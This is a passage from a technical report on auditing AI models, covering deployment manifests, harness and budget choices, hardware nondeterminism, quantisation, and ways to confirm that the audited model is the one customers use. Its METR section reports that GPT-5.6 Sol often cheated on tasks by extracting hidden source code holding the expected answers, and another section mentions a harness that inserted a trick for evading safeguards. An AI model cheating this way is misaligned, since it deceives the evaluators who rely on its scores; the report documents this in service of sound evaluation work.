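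- Once the model has given a final answer, the software should delete the earlier reasoning from the conversation. If the model has paused to call a tool, however, the software must keep the reasoning and send it back with the tool's result.

A developer's own files may give conflicting rules for formatting conversations. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user on Hugging Face reported that the template published with gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's written description of the Harmony format, mainly in how it handled tools. The developer should therefore supply sample conversations with their exact token IDs. If the auditor's software produces the same IDs, it has applied the template and tokenizer correctly for those conversations.

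OpenAI also publishes a test for hosts. As OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains, it checks whether the model calls the right tool and whether the service returns the reply in the right structure. A host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

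pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, pass@5 is 99.999% but pass^5 is only 59%. To get pass^5 above 90%, each attempt would need about a 98% chance of success. This makes pass^k much better for detecting a parser that fails occasionally.

OpenAI describes the test as a "smoke test" that doesn't guarantee accurate inference. It recommends also running longer benchmarks, such as AIME with 16 attempts per problem, and comparing the scores with its published ones.

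### The uneven start of Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 had similar trouble in April 2025. Users complained that its quality was poor. Meta's head of generative AI, quoted in VentureBeat, blamed the services' software and said he expected it to take several days to get right. A researcher quoted in the same article said Meta had also advertised a chatbot ranking that it achieved with a different version of the model from the one it released.

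A test by Digits, an accounting software company, gives some independent support to Meta's explanation. Digits' *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the company's own benchmark rose from 46.4% to 51.9% after updates to vLLM. The rate of made-up answers also rose, from 0.46% to 0.58%, though such a small difference could be chance.

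One of the errors was that vLLM rescaled queries and keys across all attention heads together, when it should have rescaled each head separately. If two heads contain the vectors (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8), rescaling each to a length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) both times. Rescaling all four numbers together leaves the second head with about (0.06, 0.08), which is ten times too small. The updates included many other changes, so nobody can tell from this test how much of the improvement came from fixing this error.

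vLLM had said at launch that it had checked the model's accuracy against Meta's official report. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an engine runs a new architecture correctly just because its developers have tested it, and should write down the engine's exact version.

### The harness and the budget

These errors all made a model look worse than it was. An auditor can also underestimate a model without making any errors, by using a harness that doesn't suit the task or by stopping too early.

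OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing the harness according to what the auditor wants to claim. To claim that a model can't do something, the auditor should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, the auditor should keep the tasks, scoring, budget and harness options the same for both. To claim that safeguards hold, the auditor should attack the safeguards with whatever tools a real attacker could make. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards this way. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted a reusable trick for evading the safeguards into each stage of a conversation.

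The playbook gives two examples of how much the setup matters. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a conversation as it grows. In another set of hacking exercises, the UK institute found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so an agent that had completed 10 steps of an attack might complete about 16. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result is a lower limit on what the models could do.

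OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals can afford that, so the 5% success rate may sound more reassuring than it should.

Other people audit OpenAI's models, and much of its advice would make those models look more dangerous. This makes the advice more credible, although a company may also like evaluators to find that its models are highly capable. OpenAI is less neutral about Codex, its own harness. It asks evaluators to test its models with at least Codex and suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. Codex is open source, but other companies' models may work better in their own harnesses. OpenAI also allows exceptions to its reporting list for security and confidentiality, which a developer could use to withhold a setting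 that readers need.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol followed part of this approach. OpenAI gave METR its Codex setup guide and the "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one. METR doesn't define "railfree", but the name suggests that this version lacked some restrictions, so refusals would be less likely to hide an ability. METR used an API, so OpenAI's software handled the tokenizer and template. An auditor running its own copy of the model would have to set those up correctly.

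METR's results also depended heavily on scoring. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable. It believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an auditor should record both.

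### Lessons from physics and power grids

Scientists who reuse each other's trained models have had to work out what should accompany the weights. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists use neural networks to pick out interesting particle collisions, and other researchers want to apply the same networks to new theories. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) reviewed several attempts by ATLAS, one of the collider's experiments, to make such reuse possible.

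One ATLAS team published its network as an ONNX file. The network's inputs were 64 calculated quantities and a score from a separate, private algorithm, which outsiders didn't know how to reproduce. Five groups added the analysis to their own software, and all got results that seemed to conflict with ATLAS's even before they applied the network. Another team published its weights and Python code without describing the inputs, the outputs or how to use the code.

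A third team published its model's weights and scores, along with code for the analysis. One of the outside groups used these and got results that agreed well with ATLAS's.

Araz and colleagues recommend giving the exact order, units and conventions of a model's inputs, the versions of the software that produced, saved and ran the model, and a plain file of sample inputs with their outputs. They found that outsiders had relied on ATLAS's code because the descriptions in its papers were usually insufficient. For chat templates too, a working program and some token IDs would probably be much clearer than several pages of explanation.

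The power-grid case is closer to an audit. Grid operators have to find the cheapest way to run their power stations without overloading any lines, and some researchers train neural networks to approximate the calculation. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) tests whether such models give the same answer when the same grid is described differently, for example with its parts listed in another order. None of the 17 configurations examined passed all 13 tests. Only two used published trained weights, because only two suitable models came with both compatible weights and a way to run them.

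They list the minimum that an independent auditor needs:

- A specific version of the weights with checksums and a fixed software environment, or a specific version of an online service.
- The order, units and scaling of the inputs.
- The meaning and unit of each output.
- The grids that the training data covered.
- Any consistency that the developer claims, such as giving the same answer when the parts are in a different order.
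- A worked example, with one input file, its encoded form and the model's numerical output.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair's experiments show why the environment is on the list. One of their models received eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise how the grid connects. If v is a correct eigenvector, −v is too, so two programs can return different answers without either being wrong. They trained the model using a GPU program to calculate eigenvectors but audited it using a CPU program. Changing only that program, with the same weights and test cases, raised the average error about sevenfold, from 0.0125 to 0.0885.

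A language model needs a longer list of settings because it samples text randomly and may use tools, but the worked example still applies directly. If the developer's reference outputs include the tool calls that the parser should find, the auditor can see which step went wrong.

### An example manifest

A manifest lists the files and settings for one set of tests. The manifest below is for an imaginary capability test of gpt-oss-120b. The model details and prompt format are real. OpenAI gives the tokenizer's size in its model card, and OpenAI (2025) released version 0.0.8 of its Harmony software in November 2025. The remaining entries are examples of what an auditor might choose. The last three columns show what each kind of study requires.

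| Setting | Example entry | Capability test | Safeguard test | Interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-120b, with a hash of every file | Required | Required | Required |
| Engine | vLLM 0.11.0 | Required | The version that serves customers | Code that exposes internal values, such as OpenAI's PyTorch version |
| Tokenizer | o200k_harmony, 201,088 tokens | Required | Required | Required |
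| Chat template | Harmony, using openai-harmony 0.0.8 | Required | Required | Required |
| System message | OpenAI's standard text, with the date fixed at 2025-06-28 | Required | Required | Required |
| Developer's instructions | Full text of the instructions for a coding agent | The most helpful instructions | The product's exact instructions | The text in each recorded run |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest level | Every level that customers can choose | The level in each recorded run |
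| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, 32 attempts per task | Required | The settings that customers can use | Not required for fixed texts |
| Context handling | Keep reasoning between tool calls; summarise at 100,000 tokens | Required | Required | Only for long conversations |
| Tool calls | Tool descriptions and parser version; no Enforcer | Required | Required | Only for runs with tools |
| Harness | Codex, with its version, prompts and retry rules | The strongest plausible one | The product's and an attacker's | Only for agent runs |
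| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt | Required | What an attacker could afford | Not required |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters off | Off, or a count of refusals | On, with the product's settings | A note of any that change internal values |
| Scoring | Cheating counts as failure | Required | Required | Only if the study scores answers |
| Internal values | Output of "model.layers.15.self_attn" | Not required | Not required | Required |
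| Worked examples | Ten conversations with token IDs, logits and parsed tool calls | Required | Required | Required |

The developer would fill in the details of the model and the product, and the auditor would add the harness, budget and scoring. The developer of a private model may not want to list its exact filter settings in a document that many people will read. It could instead put a version number in the manifest and let the auditor inspect the settings on the developer's machines.

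A developer can change a product's instructions or filters while keeping the same weights. The manifest should give the date each entry was correct, and the contract should require the developer to report any changes during the audit. Otherwise, the auditor might test filters from one date with instructions from another, a combination no customer ever used.

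## Running the model on different hardware

An auditor can match every entry in such a manifest, load exactly the files the developer sent, and still get different answers from the developer's. The usual cause is rounding. The 16-bit format BF16 (short for bfloat16) keeps only 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so a computer that needs to store 257 has to choose 256 or 258. The standard rule for ties gives 256, which makes the order of addition matter:

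```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256
256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258
```

Real software usually loses less than this. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that GPU programs commonly keep running totals in 32-bit numbers (FP32). But FP32 totals also depend slightly on the order of addition, and the program often rounds the result to BF16 before passing it on. If one order gives 256.9999 and another gives 257.0001, the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258.

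### What changes the order of addition

A layer may add up thousands of products to get a single number, and several things affect how the machine groups them:

- The chip. NVIDIA's A100 adds BF16 products in blocks of eight, and other generations of chip group them differently.
- The kernel. NVIDIA's standard library contains many kernels for multiplying matrices, and picks one according to the chip and the shapes of the arrays.
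- The batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together. In a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can work on whole sums. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and then add up the pieces.
- The parallel layout. If a developer splits a matrix between two GPUs, each may add up half the products before they combine their totals. With four GPUs, each adds up a quarter.

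Researchers disagree about how much of this is random. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the differences partly to the order in which a GPU's parallel threads happen to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this is mostly wrong. Repeating a matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result, and normally no step in running a language model depends on which core finishes first. Instead, the batch size varies, because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

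*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) supports the company's explanation. Using unmodified inference engines, Cankaya got bit-identical results after fixing the chip type, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size. The exceptions were a few models with weights quantised to whole numbers, whose kernels added partial results in whatever order they arrived. This helps auditors, because they can reproduce differences caused by a recorded batch size but not truly random ones.

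### How much the answers vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, so the engine always picked the most likely token. The company got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

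The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, again always picking the most likely token. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Its standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, about the same as if a coin toss decided whether each answer was right.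 The standard deviation of the model's answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

A model that didn't write out long reasoning varied much less on the same problems, by 1.7 points and 211 tokens. With FP32 arithmetic, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME didn't vary, but FP32 doubles the memory and time the model needs. Averaging over many sampled answers also reduced the variation. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's average score in BF16 was 0.4 points, although this test varied only the number of GPUs and the batch size.

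Changing the chip seems to affect a model's answers more than changing the batch. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answers on at least one pair of GPU types. When they repeated a test on the same GPU, at most 25% of pairs of answers differed. The two measures aren't quite the same, since a problem counts towards the first if any pair of GPU types disagrees, but the gap is large.

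Some apparent hardware differences have simpler causes. One model's chat template inserted the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that when tests ran past midnight, as many as 38% of problems could appear to depend on the GPU when none did. They held the date constant for their reported results.

### Why identical text is a poor test

Suppose a perfect copy of a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of picking a different one from the original. The chance that an answer of L tokens differs somewhere is:

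1 − (1 − p)^L = 1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

So 63% of 1,000-token answers would differ, and an auditor who required identical text would reject most answers from a perfect copy of the model. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer, virtually every answer would differ.

A 0.1% chance per token that different hardware swaps the top two tokens is realistic, and perhaps low. Cooper and colleagues compared the gap between the top two logits with how much that gap changed on another GPU. In BF16, the gap typically changed by 0.063 nats. In their models, the chance that the gap was smaller than a small x was between 0.06x and 0.17x. Since only a change in one direction can swap the tokens, this gives a rough chance of 0.2% to 0.5% per token. They also found that making the arithmetic ten times more precise makes swaps only about ten times rarer, so greater precision never eliminates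 them completely.

The acceptance test for converted models compares logits on recorded text, so one swapped token can't affect the rest of the comparison.

Near-ties between tokens can also distort an audit's findings. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. If "know" had begun a refusal and "have" a dangerous answer, the model at temperature zero would always refuse in the first set-up and always give the dangerous answer in the second. Over many samples at temperature 1, the rate of dangerous answers would rise only from about 44% to 47%. Auditors should therefore report rates over many samples whenever they can, instead of relying on one answer per question.

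### Can different machines give identical results?

Batch-invariant kernels are becoming more common. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another inference engine, built on Thinking Machines Lab's work. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek also uses them for its V4 models and claims that they add very little overhead. A developer that already serves customers with these kernels could give an auditor repeatable answers without changing how it runs its models.

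Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same answer when a model is split across a different number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with three batch sizes, making 12 set-ups. Ordinary software gave 12 different answers to each AIME problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced that to an average of 7.9 different answers per problem.

They fixed this by always adding in the same tree-shaped order. For eight numbers, the order is:

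((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can do all of this. Two GPUs can each do one half, or four can each do one pair, but the brackets stay in the same places, so the rounding is the same. With this method, all 12 set-ups gave the same answer to every problem. Answers took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary software. The method may be particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference in the router's scores can send a token to different experts.

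Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels to make results match across different chips. The kernels avoid the special matrix hardware whose rounding varies between generations of NVIDIA GPU, and they fix the order of addition based only on the size of the arrays. The matrix multiplications they tested were identical on all three GPU types. The attention kernel could still differ slightly, which changed one token out of 381,426 on one benchmark. Avoiding the matrix hardware slows the model down, so a company is unlikely to serve millions of customers this way, but an auditor could use it for repeatable tests.

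*BlockLock* (2026) describes a guarantee that a request's logits are identical whatever other requests run alongside it. The guarantee holds only within one "deployment", and each type of GPU counts as a separate deployment.

Cankaya took a different approach and wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, including every rounding step. It exactly matched the internal values of Qwen3-4B's layers on four GPU types. With such a program, an auditor could check selected results without owning the developer's hardware, though it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. The auditor would need the developer to record five things:

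- the exact type of chip
- the weights, in the quantised format that the service uses
- the parallel layout
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

The first four rarely change, and the batch size is one number per step. Small software updates may not matter. Moving between two adjacent versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed nothing in Cankaya's test, but moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal vectors by 1% to 5%.

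Much less of this work covers chips from other makers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studied how token probabilities vary, using three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Cooper and colleagues call exact agreement between different makers' chips an open problem. Cankaya expects the imitation method to work for AMD's chips, whose arithmetic other researchers have studied, but hasn't tried it. For now, an auditor whose chips come from a different company will probably need a tolerance.

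### Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It aims to give users the same quality on all of them and says it holds its implementations to strict equivalence standards. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults nevertheless made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

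One was a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

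The other two faults occurred only on TPUs. A bad configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer. This fault affected three Claude models for four days to about a week.

The last fault was harder to find. Claude calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, could switch some steps to FP32 for speed. The steps then sometimes disagreed on which token was most likely, and that token was dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When it removed the workaround in August 2025, thinking it had fixed the cause, it exposed another bug in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain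 batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

An auditor who ran a copy of Claude on NVIDIA GPUs or tested it through Bedrock would have seen neither of the TPU faults, while one who used Anthropic's own service in the last week of August might have blamed the model for them. Comparing logits wouldn't have revealed the search bug, because it affected how the software chose a token after the model had scored them all. Auditors should therefore also check which tokens the service picks. At temperature zero, for example, it should pick the token with the highest logit unless there is a near-tie.

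Anthropic's ordinary benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve customers. An auditor could reasonably ask for those tests and for the equivalence standards, which the postmortem doesn't describe in detail. If a developer uses several kinds of chip, the auditor should sample answers from each.

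### Setting a tolerance from repeated runs

The fairest way to decide how far a copy may differ from the developer's system is to measure how much that system varies between runs. Suppose the developer runs the same set of texts 20 times and uses the first run as the reference. For each of the other 19 runs, it calculates the average KL divergence from the reference, the measure that the acceptance test uses for logits. The auditor does the same for the copy.

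If the copy behaves just like another run of the original, its value is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 values, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. If the contract sets the limit at the largest of the developer's 19 values, the auditor will wrongly reject a good copy about 5% of the time. With 99 comparison runs, that rate falls to 1%. The auditor can set a limit for the largest difference at any single token in the same way.

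The runs must vary in the same ways as the real service. If the developer repeats the same batch on one server, it may get 20 identical results and a tolerance of zero, which no other machine could meet. It should use a range of the batch sizes, GPU counts and chip types with which it serves customers. The auditor should choose some of these set-ups, because a developer could include an unusually erratic one to make the tolerance too loose.

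A developer that uses only one type of chip can't measure the effect of moving to the auditor's type. The two sides could estimate it by running an open-weight model of similar design on both types of chip with the same software. Suppose the developer's own runs differ by up to 0.0006 nats on average, and the auditor's copy differs from them by 0.0009. If the open-weight model also differs by about 0.0009 between the two chips, the copy is probably fine. If it differs by only 0.0002, the auditor should look for a conversion error.

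Both sides should also test the limit on copies that ought to fail, such as one with its weights rounded to 8 bits and another with the wrong rotation setting for word order. If either copy passes, the limit is too loose or the texts are too short.

### Does the model fit?

An auditor may not be able to run a very large model at all. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion weights and stores each in one byte. It needs 1.05 terabytes of memory. A server with eight accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) of 141 GB each has:

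8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB = 1.128 terabytes

That leaves 78 GB for everything else, including the cached keys and values of the text so far. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, needs 131,072 bytes of cache for each token in BF16, or about 13 GB for a 100,000-token conversation. Five such conversations would fill most of the 78 GB. A mixture-of-experts model doesn't avoid the problem, because the router may select any expert for the next token.

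| What the auditor wants to hold in memory | Size | 141 GB accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at about 4.25 bits each | 0.56 terabytes | 4 |
| Weights at 1 byte each | 1.05 terabytes | 8 |
| Weights at 2 bytes each | 2.1 terabytes | 15 |
| Weights and a gradient for each, at 2 bytes each | 4.2 terabytes | 30 |

These minimums leave almost no memory for text. Fine-tuning all the weights would take more memory than the last row shows, because training software also stores other numbers. Training a small set of added weights takes much less memory, but may not change the model as much.

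The auditor could keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and move them to the accelerators a few layers at a time. At 50 GB per second, moving 1.05 terabytes of weights takes 21 seconds. That would be too slow for generating long answers, since the auditor might have to wait 21 seconds for every token. But a model can process a whole recorded text in one pass, so this method could work for an auditor who only wanted to read the model's activations.

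### What a quantised copy does to the findings

Quantising the model is the obvious way to fit it into less memory, but compressing it further than the version customers use is risky.

Cankaya found that quantisation format and precision caused the largest numerical differences, followed by the choice of attention software, the type of chip, and then batch size and parallel layout. A quantised copy run on the same type of chip as the original may therefore differ from it more than an unquantised copy run on a different type. Rane's tests of 8-bit image classifiers showed that a benchmark score may not reveal such differences.

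Rounding could make the copy appear more or less dangerous than the original. Safety training may have changed some weights so slightly that rounding cancels the change. If this happened to enough of the relevant weights, the copy might answer requests that the original refuses. Rounding could also damage an ability the original has, and the auditor would then underestimate the danger.

The auditor can measure the effect by sending the same dangerous requests to the copy and to the original, which runs on the developer's machines. For example, out of 1,000 requests, the copy might answer 40 that the original refuses and refuse 15 that the original answers. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

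Quantisation can even make the auditor's own results unrepeatable. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the models Cankaya tested, gave slightly different numbers each time because of how its software expanded 4-bit weights. Another quantised model gave repeatable results with one kernel but not another, so the auditor should record which kernel the engine used.

### Choosing where to run the tests

The auditor can rent the same hardware as the developer, use whatever hardware is available, shrink the model or work on the developer's machines. Each choice affects what the auditor can conclude:

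| Where the model runs | What it allows | What it does to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| The same chips, software and layout as the developer's | Repeating individual answers, perhaps exactly if the developer recorded the batch sizes | They apply directly to that platform but may miss faults on others |
| Different chips with enough memory | Using the auditor's own tools and supplier | Average rates should hold within the tolerance, but some individual answers won't recur |
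| A copy quantised for the audit | Running many tests on fewer chips | Failures need confirming on the original, and a clean result is weak evidence |
| The developer's machines | Testing the same system that customers use, without a memory problem | They can match what customers see, but the auditor depends on the developer's set-up |

Combining two of these may work best. An auditor could search for problems on a quantised copy, where tests take less compute, and then repeat the important ones on the developer's machines. If the search found 50 requests that produced dangerous answers, sampling each one 100 times on the original would take only 5,000 requests. To claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, however, the auditor would have to do most of the searching on the original, because rounding the weights may have removed the ability from the copy.

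## Confirming that the audited model is the deployed one

The public learns little from an audit if customers use a different model from the one the auditor tested. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the audited copy matches the declared model, and that the service customers use runs the same model. The auditor can check the first by comparing files. The second is harder to check because outsiders see only the service's answers.

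### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code for the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the auditor's weight file has the declared hash, it is bit for bit the declared file. A developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

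A hash in the EU form's authenticity field identifies only a file. It doesn't show how the model behaves or whether any server is running it. It also can't show that two files are similar. Suppose a developer declares weights with hash A, converts them to safetensors for the auditor, which gives hash B, and serves customers an 8-bit version with hash C. Comparing the three hashes wouldn't show that the auditor's file contains exactly the same numbers as the declared one, or that the customers' version doesn't.

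The developer therefore needs to sign a record of each conversion. The record should include the hashes of the input and output files, the converter's version and settings, and any sample inputs used for quantisation. Someone with the original files can check the record by running the conversion again. If the converter is deterministic, the new output will have the recorded hash.

Even a perfect record doesn't establish that the audit's findings about version B apply to version C, so the auditor still has to compare how the two versions behave.

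### Signing the package

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouches for it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing all of a model's files together. The Open Source Security Foundation's AI group formalised it in June 2025, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain. A simplified version for a small model would contain:

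```
config.json                         hash
tokenizer.json                      hash
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors    hash
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors    hash
signature covering the whole list
```

The signature is in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to change the model's own files. To verify the package, the auditor checks the signature, recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the list. If someone has replaced the tokenizer, the check fails even though the weights are intact.

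*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS and explains some of its design. Hashing each file separately lets a computer process several large files at once and lets an auditor verify only the files they plan to use. OMS works with a company's existing keys, but it also supports short-lived certificates, which reduce the damage if someone steals a key. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

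CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can validly sign a model that contains a backdoor, or sign one model and serve another. CoSAI also recommends checking the signature just before the software loads the model, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check. An auditor who can inspect the servers should ask for evidence of this check.

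OMS has an optional section for annotations, where a developer could perhaps put the parameter count and other parts of the declaration, though full support for annotations was still to come when OMS was released. CoSAI also describes signed claims about how someone made a model from particular inputs, which is what a conversion record needs. A signature doesn't prove that such a claim is true, so the reader has to decide whether to trust the signer.

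### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a statement that an enclave's hardware signs about what the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that nobody should be able to extract. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the hash of software they have inspected. The software can then add the hash of the model's weights to a signed statement.

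Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an audit to a service:

1. If the model is too large for the audit machine, an enclave quantises it and signs a statement linking the original's hash to the new one.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result in a public log, with the hashes of the model and tests.
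3. Another enclave serves customers. It loads the model only if the hash matches the log, and attaches a signed statement to each reply that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

They tested this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which run on CPUs, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A GPU running the 16-bit model without an enclave generated 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of a CPU without an enclave relative to the GPU. Adding the enclave made the CPU about 2.2 times as expensive.

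Enclaves on GPUs are much faster. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced throughput by 15.4% with one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 requests at once. A busy commercial service is more like the second case, though it may need many GPUs for one model. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that GPU enclaves didn't support several GPUs together.

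Attestation depends on the manufacturer being honest and the chip having no serious flaw, and researchers have already broken some enclaves. The signed statement includes the software version, so an auditor can reject versions with known faults. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust, but this also creates more places where the model could leak.

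The auditor also needs to have inspected the attested software, because a signature over an unknown program proves only that the program ran. If a service uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic's does, attestation from the NVIDIA machines doesn't cover the rest.

The first of the three steps has another weakness. The attestation proves where the quantised model came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the quantised model, deploy the full one and treat the audit as a valid approximation. In their tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark and the 16-bit model 58.9%, although part of that difference came from how much text the models could handle.

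### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and stops the developer from changing them later. It can then supply a proof with each answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the developer or a chip manufacturer.

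*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an early system for audits. The developer commits to its training data and proves that training on that data produced the committed weights. An auditor can then name any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted images, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

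ZKAudit worked on small image classifiers and a simple film recommender. An audit could cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for the recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The system hides the weights and data but reveals the architecture, which a frontier developer may also want to protect.

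Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to generate a proof for one text on Llama 2 13B. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, which assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token. But the per-token figure reported in *Sable* (2026) implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,048 tokens, so a developer that proved a finished answer in one pass would need minutes.

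*Sable* can prove a 1,000-token text on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-32B in roughly 15 to 24 seconds, judging by its proving time per weight and token. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. The system doesn't yet hide the weights, but the paper also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses 17 billion for each token. At the reported rate, a 1,000-token text would take about 10 seconds on one H100 GPU.

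Proofs of training have also improved. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights. The proving work for one 512-token check took 130.6 seconds, and committing to the weights took about another two minutes per billion weights.

These times are still long compared with running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that published systems take 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, and that the two with a reported baseline slow the model down by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls commercial proof systems for language models early-stage infrastructure. An auditor could ask for proofs of a few dozen answers, but proving every answer a company sends would take a lot of computation.

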